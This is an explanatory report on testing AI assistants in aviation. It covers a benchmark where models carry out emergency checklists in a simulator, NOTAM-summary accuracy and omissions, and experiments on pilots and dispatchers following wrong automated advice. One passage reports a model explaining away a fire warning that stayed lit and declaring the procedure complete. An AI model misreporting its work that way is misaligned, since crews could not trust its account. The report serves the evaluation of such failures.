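One of these procedures is for an engine fire in the Piper. The handbook says to open the cowl flap, a hinged panel that controls the flow of cooling air through the engine compartment. Three of the models closed it on the burning side, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote that this would "starve fire of oxygen". In 12 runs per model, Qwen3.7 Max made this mistake 11 times, Kimi K2.6 ten times and DeepSeek-V4 Pro eight times. The weakest model never gave this reason, but it failed all 12 runs.

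Everyone knows that fire needs air, so a pilot who reads "cowl flap closed, to starve the fire" has no particular reason to doubt it. Qwen3.7 Max also handled engine fires in the Cessna correctly in all six of its runs, so a pilot who had seen it do that would have had some grounds for trusting it in the Piper. (The two procedures differ in other ways too, so the cowl flap may not account for the whole difference.)

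The models made two opposite mistakes in handling the electrical fire in the Cessna. Under the handbook procedure, the crew must make sure the fire is out before letting in outside air. In at least one run, each of the four models opened the vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on. The procedure also requires the crew to turn certain equipment back on once the fire is out and they need power again. Three models left some of it off, on the grounds that this was safer after an electrical fire.

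In one run, DeepSeek-V4 Pro correctly turned off the main electrical supply, closed the vents and used the extinguisher. But it left the standby battery connected because it treated this as the normal setting, so the simulated fire kept burning. The fire warning was still on in each of the model's next five checks, but the model reasoned that the light might stay on until somebody reset it. It then opened the vents, restored the power and declared the procedure complete.

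That run began with a plausible error and continued because the model explained away the evidence against it. A crew member reading only the explanation might well accept it, since warning lights sometimes stay on after a fault has cleared.

The mistake with the most drastic result was shutting down the engine because the propeller was turning too fast. The Piper's handbook says to reduce power and airspeed and keep the engine running, but three of the four models shut it down in all six of their runs. DeepSeek-V4 Pro noted that the propeller was still turning at 2,710 revolutions per minute, ten above the limit, and concluded that its speed control had failed. A second model asked to check this conclusion would most likely have agreed.

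The reason a model states for an action may not be what produced the action. This hardly matters for a pilot, because an assistant that explains its advice would show the pilot much the same stated reason.

### Why better models improved less on these tasks

Yuan and colleagues then compared the 20 tasks from those four procedures with the other 53. For each group, they plotted the 12 models' success rates against their overall success rates and fitted a straight line. The slope was 0.38 for the 20 tasks and 1.23 for the rest, so a model that was 10 percentage points better overall was typically about 4 points better on the tasks with shared wrong reasons and 12 points better on the others. Because the two groups together make up the overall rate, one slope must be above 1 if the other is below it, so the two slopes are a single finding.

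To check whether difficulty alone explained the result for the 20 tasks with shared wrong reasons, Yuan and colleagues picked 20 of the other tasks on which the four weakest models did equally badly, succeeding about 5% of the time. The slope for the matched tasks was 1.42. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 80% of its runs on the matched tasks and in 40% on the tasks with shared wrong reasons.

The way the tasks were chosen could still have exaggerated the effect. They went into the group because at least three of four specific models had failed on those procedures for similar reasons. Two of those four were among the better models, so including all four in the fit lowers the slope. The effect is smaller but remains when a line is fitted only to the paper's scores for the other eight models. The slope is then about 0.49 for these tasks and 1.19 for the rest.

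With so few models, the exact slopes are not very reliable. Much of the rise on the 20 tasks comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.1 succeeded in 53% of its runs overall and DeepSeek-V4 Flash in 29%, but on these tasks they scored only 10% and 12%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40% on them, so higher scores are possible.

This could lower the catch rate as models improve, since a growing share of their remaining errors come with a good explanation.

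### What the test leaves open

The models had no handbook and were instructed to recall the procedures from their own knowledge. None of the lookup tools returned a checklist. A commercial assistant would normally search the manual before answering, so 72.6% does not estimate how such a product would perform.

Supplying the handbook might remove many of the errors. The instruction to open the cowl flap is only a few words long, and a model given the handbook page would probably follow it. The handbook is less certain to fix the electrical fire error, because the model already had the evidence it needed and misinterpreted it. A search might also return the Cessna's engine-fire procedure when the fire is in the Piper. Yuan and colleagues' scores cannot distinguish these cases, so the most useful next experiment would run the same tasks with no handbook, with the right page and with the wrong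 one.

Both aircraft are light, propeller-driven types with published handbooks, which may have been in the models' training data. An airliner has many more systems, and airlines do not usually publish their own procedures. A model working from memory would probably do worse on airliners, so the quality of the search matters more.

The set of tasks is also small for a safety claim. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 73 independent tasks would support an error rate below about 4%. If the tasks count as only 12 trials, one for each procedure, the bound rises to about 22%.

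*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best performer on a general reliability test in November, so GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's best model. A newer model could well beat 72.6%, but its score on the 20 tasks with shared wrong reasons would be more interesting.

The model in this test operates the switches itself, whereas an assistant would only advise the crew. Each wrong action corresponds to wrong advice, and only trials with pilots can show how often crews would follow it.

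### Right once and right every time

Testers who run each task several times commonly score the results in one of two ways. They count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once, which shows what it is capable of, or only if it succeeds every time. The stricter score is more relevant to a cockpit, because a crew in an emergency asks once and cannot pick the best of several answers.

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on another. In AeroCopilotBench, 12 models each attempted 73 tasks three times, and in 31% of these sets of three attempts the model had both successes and failures. Even GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on at least 21 tasks. Of its 159 successful runs, 117 came from the 39 tasks it always solved. The other 42 came from the remaining 34 tasks, with at most two on each.

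GPT-5.6 Sol could usually perform the steps it omitted. Yuan and colleagues recorded 25 cases in which it left out a required step in a failed run, and in 22 of them it carried out that step in another run of the same task. A developer could catch many such omissions by running the model several times and comparing the results, but this would help less with errors that recur. When Qwen3.7 Max failed to meet a goal or broke a constraint, it did the same in at least one of its other two runs 88% of the time.

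*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the test on which GPT-6.2 Astra came first, shows that models are also inconsistent on much easier work. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

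Part of that drop would occur even if errors were scattered at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The questions are also unusually difficult for AI, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved understanding images, so the result matters more for an assistant that reads airport charts than for one that searches text. The 85.8% therefore doesn't predict how often an assistant will fail in service, but it does show that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct, even when the question has barely changed.

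### How to build such a test for another aircraft

The method in AeroCopilotBench would work for other aircraft if their procedures are detailed enough to mark against. One instruction from the Cessna handbook shows what each part involves. When the electrical system's voltage is too high, the crew has to reduce the electrical load, which includes turning off the second avionics switch. An exception applies to flight in cloud.

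| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Source clause | Second avionics switch off, but "KEEP ON if in clouds" |
| Goal | In clear air, the switch is off when the model finishes |
| Forbidden action | In cloud, turning the switch off at any time |
| Variant with a different answer | The same fault, with the aircraft in cloud |
| Variant with the same answer | The same fault, with the captain's message reworded |

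The test team should start from a clause in the procedure and record its exact wording and page, so that anyone can check the marking. The goal describes the final state of the cockpit. The team should state when each forbidden action is forbidden, because many are wrong only before or during something else. An expert should look first for clauses that contradict common sense or differ from those of a similar aircraft, because a model is most likely to give a plausible reason for the wrong action in these cases.

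The team then has to check that the test passes the correct sequence of actions and fails sequences with one deliberate mistake. While building their tasks, Yuan and colleagues also tried them on a model that was not among the 12, to find clues that gave away the answer, states that blocked progress and loopholes in the scoring. If several models later agree on an answer that the marking rejects, the team should reread the clause. The models' agreement may reveal an error in the key, as it did in Pre-Flight, or they may all be making the same mistake.

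Three runs per task are enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but they will miss many occasional errors. If a model leaves out a step in one run out of ten, three runs have a 73% chance of missing the problem. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Rewording the captain's message should not change the model's actions, so any difference points to unreliability. Putting the aircraft in cloud, however, should change what the model does with the switch. A model that turns it off in both clear air and cloud may have learned the general procedure without the exception, and a test that included only clear air would not reveal this gap.

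If the assistant searches documents, the team should also run each task with the correct page, with the page for a similar aircraft and with no page. Because the assistant only gives advice, the team needs a program, or a person who is not allowed to use their own judgment, to carry out each recommendation exactly as written. The simulator can then score the result in the same way. The team should keep some tasks private, since developers may otherwise train later models on them.

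## Tests of the model alone on dispatch and flight-planning work

Testers can check an assistant's answers about an emergency procedure against the published checklist. Dispatchers work with notices, forecasts and schedules that change by the hour, and most of their decisions have no such reference. A team testing a dispatcher's assistant first has to decide what counts as a correct answer and who is qualified to judge it.

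### What counts as correct

| Output | A correct answer | Who or what can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist of NOTAMs | Includes every notice that could change the plan for this flight | Dispatchers who have each read the full list |
| Weather reading | Gives the right conditions for the right place and hour, and what they mean for the flight | Decoding software for the values, a dispatcher for the meaning |
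| Route or fuel suggestion | Is legal, within the aircraft's limits and carries enough fuel | Approved planning software for the numbers, a dispatcher for the choice |
| Answer from the operations manual | Follows the current edition and applies to this case | The airline department that maintains the manual |

Coded airport weather reports follow a fixed grammar, so ordinary software can decode the wind and visibility and compare them with the model's reading, but no software can settle whether a 30% chance of fog justifies another half hour of fuel.

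The shortlist is harder to mark because whether a notice matters depends on the flight. A notice that an airport closes at 22:00 matters little for a flight due at 18:00, but the dispatcher of a flight due at 21:50 needs to see it.

### How well models read notices

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Knots*, collected 12,347 notices from around the world. Two dispatchers independently recorded what each notice meant, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Interpreting a notice often requires background knowledge. For example, if a runway's approach lights are down to 300 m, the runway now has only a basic lighting system, but this isn't stated in the notice.

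The researchers tested five models and reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's items that are right) with recall (the share of the right items that the model found). Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five worked examples in its instructions, did best, scoring 96% on landing aids, 84% on runways and taxiways, and 77% on airspace. The airspace notices were more than three times as long as those on landing aids, and the model had to apply more rules to them. Having a model recheck its doubtful answers corrected some errors but occasionally made correct answers wrong.

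The same group's *NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, in which an answer counts only if every field is right. Across four groups of notices, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 82.8% and GPT-4o 78.5%. On runway notices, they scored 79% and 77%. A smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 84% on runway notices, so it still made at least one error in about one in six of them.

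In the paper's example of what simpler systems often miss, a notice closes a whole airport, and the system records the closed airport but not its runway. A dispatcher who searches the output for closed runways will not find that runway.

All of these models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. But a high score on *NOTAM-Evolve* does not show whether a model can work out how much of a partly closed runway remains open, because the instructions for runway notices require it to treat a partial closure as a full one. In the earlier case, where resurfacing closed 300 m of a 2,000 m runway, a model that followed this cautious rule would report the whole runway closed, even though 1,700 m remained open.

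### Why omissions are hard to see

Omission is the typical error that looks plausible in a dispatcher's assistant. A summary that leaves out a closed taxiway reads as well as a complete one, and perhaps better, because it is shorter. Somebody might question an invented number because it is on the screen, but a dispatcher can find an omission only by reading the original notices.

*Semantics-Aware Prompting for Translating NOtices To AirMen* (Dani, Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2025) compared six models' plain-English versions of 270 notices with versions by pilots and air traffic control experts. One notice, from Spokane airport, lists 25 taxiways and holding pads with de-icing liquid on part of the surface and patchy frost on the rest. A machine version mentioned the frost but left out the liquid and a stretch of Taxiway C. In a note beside it, the researchers point out only the missing liquid.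 They seem to have overlooked the other omission, even though they were looking for omissions in an example they had picked themselves.

A better version restored both the liquid and Taxiway C. But both machine versions shortened "G1, G2, G3, G5, G6" to "G1 to G6", which adds G4, a taxiway the notice does not list. In another example, crews were still clearing snow from all surfaces at Savoonga airport in Alaska. Three versions left out "all surfaces", and a fourth described the work as complete.

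Dani and colleagues had trouble finding pilots to judge the translations, so they relied on automatic scores, several of which count the words that two texts share. A word-overlap score barely changes when a translation replaces "in progress" with "complete". *SynopticBench* (2026) reports the same weakness in scores for machine-written weather discussions, which could not show whether a text covered the main features of the weather. The paper adds a score for whether the text puts the right pressure systems in the right places. A test of NOTAM summaries could similarly list the facts in each notice and count how many the summary preserves.

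People miss notices in the full list too. In 2017 an Air Canada A320 nearly landed on a taxiway at San Francisco where four airliners were waiting. According to AIN's *Notams Finally Getting Fixed* (2025), the notice about the closed parallel runway was on page 8 of a 27-page briefing, after 14 less urgent ones. All ten pilots interviewed for *Virtual flight deck crew assistance utilizing artificial intelligence methods to interpret NOTAMs* (Dieter, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) complained of too much information. An assistant that misses a few notices could therefore still be an improvement, but showing this would require experiments with dispatchers.

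Some flight-planning software already removes notices by fixed rules. NAVBLUE's *NOTAM Filtering*, a guide for airlines, tells users to specify the notices they do not want to see and warns that filtering has broad consequences. An airline can read its own filter to find out what it excludes, but it has no such rule to read when a language model summarizes the notices.

### Sixty notices, three that matter

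In another invented case, an evening flight has 60 notices, fewer than the 80 to 120 that Dani and colleagues give as usual for a briefing. Three could change the plan: the destination's runway is shorter than normal, its instrument landing system is out of service, and the alternate airport closes at 22:00. The other 57 concern things like cranes and taxiway repairs.

The table compares three assistants. "Sorted correctly" counts the important notices on the shortlist and the unimportant ones left off it.

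| Shortlist | Sorted correctly | Important notices found |
|---|---|---|
| The two notices about the destination | 59 of 60 (98%) | 2 of 3 |
| Nothing at all | 57 of 60 (95%) | 0 of 3 |
| All three, plus seven that do not matter | 53 of 60 (88%) | 3 of 3 |

A dispatcher would want the assistant in the bottom row, even though it has the lowest accuracy. Most of the accuracy score comes from the 57 unimportant notices, so an assistant can score 98% and still let a flight leave with an alternate that will be closed. Testers should score recall on the important notices separately and count the flights on which the assistant found all of them. If it finds each important notice 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it will miss at least one of the three on about one flight in seven.

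Published results show the same gap. Rey Orozco, Viso Dominguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Semi-supervised Approach to Multi-label Classification of NOTAMs using BERT*, trained an older, smaller kind of language model to attach labels such as "runway" and "closure" to notices. On 1,700 test notices with 11 possible labels, it was right about whether a label applied 98.4% of the time. But 12.5% of the notices had at least one wrong label, and the model missed 6% of the closures.

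*Knots* includes a more direct test of omission. An expert went through 500 notices and marked useful details that the standard fields do not cover, such as snow or a restriction on certain aircraft. A single small model, GPT-4.1 nano, found 83% of these details. When Liu and colleagues split the work into several steps, the same model found 96%, but 16% of what it reported was not on the expert's list. Adding a stage that criticised and tidied the results halved the unwanted items to 8% but reduced the share of useful details found to 93%. The longer list produced without that stage may be better for a dispatcher, since an extra item takes a few seconds to read, but a long enough list would bring back the problem that the assistant was meant to solve.

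By the rule of three, showing that the assistant's recall is above 99% requires a test on about 300 important notices with no misses. At three important notices per flight, experts would have to read 6,000 notices from 100 flights. They should mark the important ones before they see the assistant's shortlist, so that it does not influence them. The 300 also have to be different notices, since repeats of the same runway closure add little.

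### Replaying past flights

An airline can also test an assistant on past flights. For each flight, the test team collects the notices, weather, aircraft data and schedule that the dispatcher had when releasing it, gives them to the assistant, and compares the assistant's suggestion with the dispatcher's choice. Some of this material is easy to get. *Physics-Informed Lightweight Machine Learning for Aviation Visibility Nowcasting Across Multiple Climatic Regimes* (2025), for example, points to a public archive of past airport weather reports at Iowa State University.

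The team has to exclude any information that arrived after the dispatcher signed the release. If the archive holds only the last version of a forecast, it may include a fog warning issued an hour later, and the test will make the assistant's advice look better than it would have been at the time.

Agreement with the dispatcher is weaker evidence of the assistant's accuracy than it seems, because mistakes they share count as successes. Suppose that each flight has one right choice, that dispatchers chose wrongly on 3% of past flights, and that the assistant agrees with them on 95%. The assistant's error rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 8%. It would be 2% if the assistant was right every time the dispatcher was wrong. It would be 8% if the assistant repeated all of the dispatchers' mistakes and made others on another 5% of flights.

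A model trained on people's past decisions can learn their oversights along with their expertise, which may make it more likely to make the same mistakes they do. EUROCONTROL, which manages the flow of air traffic across Europe, trained a classifier to score notices by how relevant its staff had found similar ones. The classifier sorts the notices without removing any, which limits the harm if it ranks one too low.

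Disagreement doesn't prove an error either. Two alternates may be equally good, or the dispatcher may have known from a phone call that one had no parking left. A better method is to have experienced dispatchers judge both choices without knowing which was the assistant's. They should review every disagreement, and a random sample of agreements to catch any mistakes the assistant and the dispatcher both made. They should also ignore how the flight turned out.

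Most archived flights are routine, so the team will want to add cases with fog, closures or diversions. It should report the results for those cases separately, because an error rate measured on bad days does not apply to an average day.

Some measures do not depend on the dispatcher's choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers models drafting flight plans around wind and hazards, mentions conflict rates and delay times. But replaying past flights cannot show what a dispatcher would have done with the model's advice. Akhtar, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers*, notes that researchers have validated tools for predicting delays and fuel use mostly on historical data, with little published evidence of how dispatchers use the predictions when they release a flight. Shadow running on live flights would at least avoid the gaps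 in archived data.

### Checking the numbers independently

Testers can check the assistant's fuel, weight and runway performance figures by calculation instead of asking an expert. They enter the flight into the airline's approved planning and performance software and compare its figures with the assistant's.

Suppose a flight needs 7,200 kg of fuel for the trip, 360 kg for contingencies, 1,100 kg to reach the alternate and 1,200 kg as a final reserve, which makes 9,860 kg. The assistant suggests 9,500 kg, which looks reasonable but leaves out the contingency fuel. Comparing it with the correct total shows that 360 kg are missing. The same method works for take-off weight, where the software adds up the aircraft, passengers, cargo and fuel, and for the runway length needed at that weight. Because software marks the answers, a team can run very large numbers of cases.

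But the testers should take the opening hours, weather and weights for the calculation from the original sources, not from the assistant's plan. Suppose the alternate in the plan closes before the flight could get there, and reaching the next suitable airport takes 1,900 kg of fuel instead of 1,100 kg. The flight then needs 10,660 kg. If the testers copy the alternate from the plan, the software will also calculate 9,860 kg, and the flight will be 800 kg short of fuel.

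Several of the dispatcher's tasks cannot be checked by calculation, such as deciding which notices matter or whether forecast thunderstorms call for a different route. When the model quotes a rule from the operations manual, software can confirm that the rule exists and comes from the current edition. This would catch an invented or outdated rule, but not a genuine rule about a different situation.

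### What companies have published about accuracy

Sellers of several commercial tools describe safeguards but give no error rate. *ForeFlight's Newest Feature ClearNOTAMs Brings Clarity to Critical Flight Information* (2026), Jeppesen ForeFlight's launch statement for its notice summaries, says that the product has extensive automated cross-checks. It also reports that pilots in early testing spent much less time on notices and felt more confident that they understood them. It does not report whether the pilots understood the notices correctly, and a pilot might feel just as confident after reading a summary that left something out.

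The design limits the damage. AIN's *Artificial Intelligence Powers New Jeppesen ForeFlight Features* (2026) explains that the app translates each notice separately and shows the original when it cannot produce a proper translation. Users can check the originals and report errors. This prevents the app from dropping a whole notice, but it may still drop a detail, and users will report only the errors they spot. ForeFlight's product page says the model is designed to discard long strings of numbers as clutter. Most pilots probably want this, but a test should check what those strings contained.

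The Weather Company sells NOTAM summaries to dispatchers, and Breeze Airways uses them. In AviationPros' *The Weather Company Debuts Smart NOTAMs to Save Time in the Cockpit* (2025), the company's head of aviation says the product helps ensure that "no critical detail is missed", but the article gives no figure for missed details to support this claim. The company logs each summary, traces it to the source notices and scores it automatically for signs of invented content. The article names two performance measures, relevance and conciseness, but a summary can become more concise by leaving out something important. The original notices remain available here too.

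Ryan gives no accuracy results for Jeppesen ForeFlight's Airflow agents, which suggest responses to disruptions, but reports that the system shows its reasoning and that people make the decisions. Companies also have some freedom to decide which notices to put first. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, reported that the official behind a new NOTAM system had offered app makers expert help in working out how to rank notices.

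An airline considering one of these products could do much of the testing itself. Its dispatchers could mark the important notices for a few hundred of its past flights and count how many the summaries leave out.

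## Experiments that gave pilots and dispatchers wrong computer advice

To measure how often people follow an assistant's wrong advice, researchers have to give such advice to people who know the job and watch what they do. The experiments closest to an assistant's work are about thirty years old. They used route-planning software and cockpit warnings, not language models, but the participants were working airline pilots and dispatchers, and the advice was plausible.

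### Thirty pilots and a route between two storms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how pilots change their route when the weather ahead turns bad. They built a planning tool with a map of the United States, the current weather, a one-hour forecast, and fuel and arrival estimates for up to four routes. The thirty pilots in the study came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. After about an hour and a half of training, each pilot worked through the same four flights, thinking aloud.

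The tool came in three versions, and ten pilots used each. In the manual version, the pilot drew a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and altitudes. In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had all these features and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the flight came up. All three gave access to the same weather data.

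The computer gave the bad advice on the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The automatic version suggested an eastern route between two large thunderstorms, because the computer treated the forecast as certain and the forecast showed no turbulence or rain along that route. But summer storms in Texas are very hard to predict, and these two could have merged with the aircraft between them. A western route was better, and the computer would have found it for any pilot who relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain.

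| Version | Took the poor eastern route | Worked out routes on more than one side of the storms |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The pilots who took the computer's route had also looked at other information. All 30 pilots looked at the radar picture of the storms, and nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out an alternative in detail, more than in either of the other groups.

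Several pilots in the automatic group went wrong in how they compared the routes. They noted the computer's eastern route, plotted a western one, and rejected the western one when they saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third. They then accepted the eastern route by default, without asking what would happen if the forecast was wrong. They had examined their own route more critically than the computer's. One of them said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route.

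The first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, shows how the suggestion had this effect. All 30 pilots went north of a line of storms that blocked the way. Eighteen of the 20 who had the computer's help took its route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Of the ten pilots who planned manually, two chose that route and six kept further away. They had to pick each leg themselves, so at one point they saw a close-up map with the storm right beside the next leg, and they began to wonder whether it might move. The pilots with the computer's help mostly saw a finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

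Both routes were reasonable in that case, so nobody made an error. But Layton and colleagues had not predicted the difference, and they admitted that, as designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty in the weather much as the pilots had. They also considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because it doesn't identify which feature of the tool changed the pilots' thinking.

The suggestions also helped pilots avoid some inefficient routes. On the second flight, four of the ten manual pilots went south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. All ten pilots with the automatic version took the better northern route. On the Texas flight, one manual pilot went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route. An airline that banned suggestions to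 keep its pilots alert would have to accept more mistakes like these.

In the Texas result, one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' technical report on the experiment. The counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten, and a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time even if the two designs were equally safe. The difference on the first flight is much stronger evidence, because it had less than a 1 in 200 chance of arising by luck. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a computer's suggestion changes what pilots think about, but only suggestive evidence on how often this leads them into a bad decision.

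### Dispatchers with the same tool

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes all day and so might be harder to mislead. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith (1997) drew on results from 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots and concluded that a suggestion shown while people are still working out the problem for themselves can affect both how they assess the situation and how they compare the options. A poor suggestion can push them strongly towards a poor decision.

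For validation, the effect of bad advice on how people assess the situation is more worrying than its effect on their final choice. A dispatcher who starts with a route already on the screen will tend to check whether the storms touch that route, when it would be more useful to ask where the storms could be in an hour. Asking the dispatcher to think again might be enough if the advice changed only the final choice, but thinking again from the same starting point is likely to produce the same answer. The usual safety argument for an assistant is that a qualified person makes the decision. That argument depends on the person having formed an independent view of the problem, which an early suggestion makes less likely.

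### A false engine fire

No single fact proved the Texas route wrong, so a pilot had to weigh the risks. Researchers at NASA and the University of Illinois tested simpler cases, in which other instruments flatly contradicted the computer. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes simulated flights by "glass-cockpit" pilots, who fly aircraft with computer screens in place of most dials. The automation sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a false indication.

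The best-known of these events was a false engine-fire alert. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the crew-alerting system then indicated a fire, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

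Automation bias is one explanation for the shutdown. Another is caution, since shutting down a healthy engine is usually much less dangerous than ignoring a burning one, and a pilot could have good reasons to obey a doubtful warning. Aviation Today raises the possibility of self-doubt. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something before he suspects the computer. These explanations call for different remedies from an assistant's designers, but the shutdown alone does not show whether the pilot looked at the five indicators and chose to be cautious or never looked at them.

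Interviewing the pilots afterwards isn't a reliable check either. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot might sincerely recall a high temperature reading that the simulator never displayed. Interviews will therefore tend to exaggerate how well the evidence supported the computer, and a crew that has followed bad advice in service may file no report because they remember the evidence as agreeing with it.

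### Accountability, a second person and training

Mosier and colleagues tested whether pilots would check automation more carefully if they were made accountable for their performance, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact, and conscientious people may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A captain's legal responsibility for a flight is imposed from outside, like the accountability that had no significant effect in the experiment.

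Most of the evidence on a second crew member comes from students. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two experiments with a simple flight task. In the first, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

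The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They guessed, on average, that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. People can evidently underrate a system's reliability and still follow it when it is wrong, so surveying pilots about their trust in an assistant is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch its errors.

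The aid still improved the students' total score, from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. If all 100 events mattered equally, the aid would be worth having. An airline would need to know whether the events students now missed were more serious than the ones the aid helped them with.

The second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Across both groups, they missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference. Pairs should have missed roughly 0.6 events if their members had watched independently. The partner also had to solve multiplication problems, meant to imitate a co-pilot's other work, which may help explain the result. Airline crews have practised cross-checking for years and may do better. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA simulation in which two-pilot crews showed the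 same bias, but that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help the students, and neither did telling them in training that they must verify. A third group learned about the specific errors people make with automated aids and how to avoid them. These students followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This makes some sense, because people have no instruction to check when the aid fails to announce an event.

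### Is it a problem of attention?

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argue that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with watching the automation, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. Experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias. Teams as well as individuals show automation bias, and they conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

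Teaching students about the bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third but did not prevent the errors entirely. The reduction is useful, but an airline could not base a safety argument on it.

Divided attention explains the students' errors well, because they also had a joystick to manage, but it explains the Texas flight less well. The Texas pilots had no competing task and looked at the radar, and most of the automatic group worked out a second route. Their main problem was not knowing what to ask about what they saw. Lightening a pilot's workload should therefore help with errors like the students' but might do little for errors like those on the Texas flight.

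In newer experiments, such as those by Gegoff and colleagues on uncrewed vehicles and by Dissanayake and colleagues on AI-written code, people also let errors through, but the tasks differ too much to give a single rate at which pilots would catch errors. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, treats automation bias as a serious problem for current AI systems, with examples of harm ranging from false legal accusations to death. These cases show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but they don't show how often a dispatcher would follow a bad recommendation.

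### How to plant an error

A team validating an assistant today could borrow much from these experiments. For example, a trial could use the invented evening flight from the previous section, where three of the 60 notices matter. One closes the alternate airport at 22:00, and a flight that diverted there would arrive at 22:20. In the trial, the assistant recommends that alternate and omits the closure from its summary of the notices.

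The team first has to check that the advice is both credible and wrong. A few dispatchers who are not in the trial can read the advice without the notices. If they object at once, the error is too crude to count as plausible. A second panel should then see all the documents, with no time limit, and agree that the advice is wrong. The fourth flight in the pilot experiment shows why this agreement is needed. Ten of the 30 pilots went south of a storm to be sure of avoiding it, although that route needed about three more minutes and 2% more fuel than the northern one. The computer had recommended north to the automatic group. If the researchers had scored that recommendation as an error, they would have been measuring the pilots' tolerance for risk.

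Dispatchers must also be able to find the evidence against the advice. In the trial, the closure notice should be in the full list, about as hard to find as on a normal evening. If the team leaves the notice out, dispatchers can catch the error only by luck, but if the team puts it first and in capital letters, nearly everyone will catch the error and the result will make the assistant look better than it is.

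On the Texas flight, a control group of ten pilots worked without the assistant, and one of them still chose the bad eastern route. He picked one navigation point at a time, turned away from the nearest storm on the forecast map, and never compared the two sides. He was also using the forecast for a part of the flight where he needed the current weather, which showed no storm there. Without the control group, the researchers would have blamed the computer for every pilot who went east.

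A third group should receive correct advice, because the harm from following wrong advice means little until the team knows how much correct advice helps. Suppose the trial has 40 dispatchers in each group, with these invented results:

| Group | Chose the alternate that would be closed |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Correct advice | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Wrong advice | 18 of 40 (45%) |

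If these rates hold in service, the assistant reduces the number of flights with a closed alternate as long as its advice is wrong on fewer than 25% of such flights. (At 25%, the weighted average of the 45% rate with wrong advice and the 5% rate with correct advice is 15%, the same as with no assistant.) If dispatchers become less careful because errors are rare, and 90% of them follow the wrong advice, the break-even point falls to about 12%. An assistant could still be wrong less often than that. It would then help on the whole but also cause some errors that dispatchers would not have made alone, and the airline would have to decide whether it can accept those.

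The team also needs to record whether people checked the advice, because their final choice does not show this. Software can log whether each dispatcher opened the closure notice before signing the release, and for how long. But such a log would have shown only that all 30 pilots looked at the storms over Texas, not what they were checking for. Layton and colleagues learned that because the pilots talked as they worked. Talking may make people more careful, so the team could ask only a separate, smaller group to do it. At the end, the team should ask people what they remember and compare their answers with the log.

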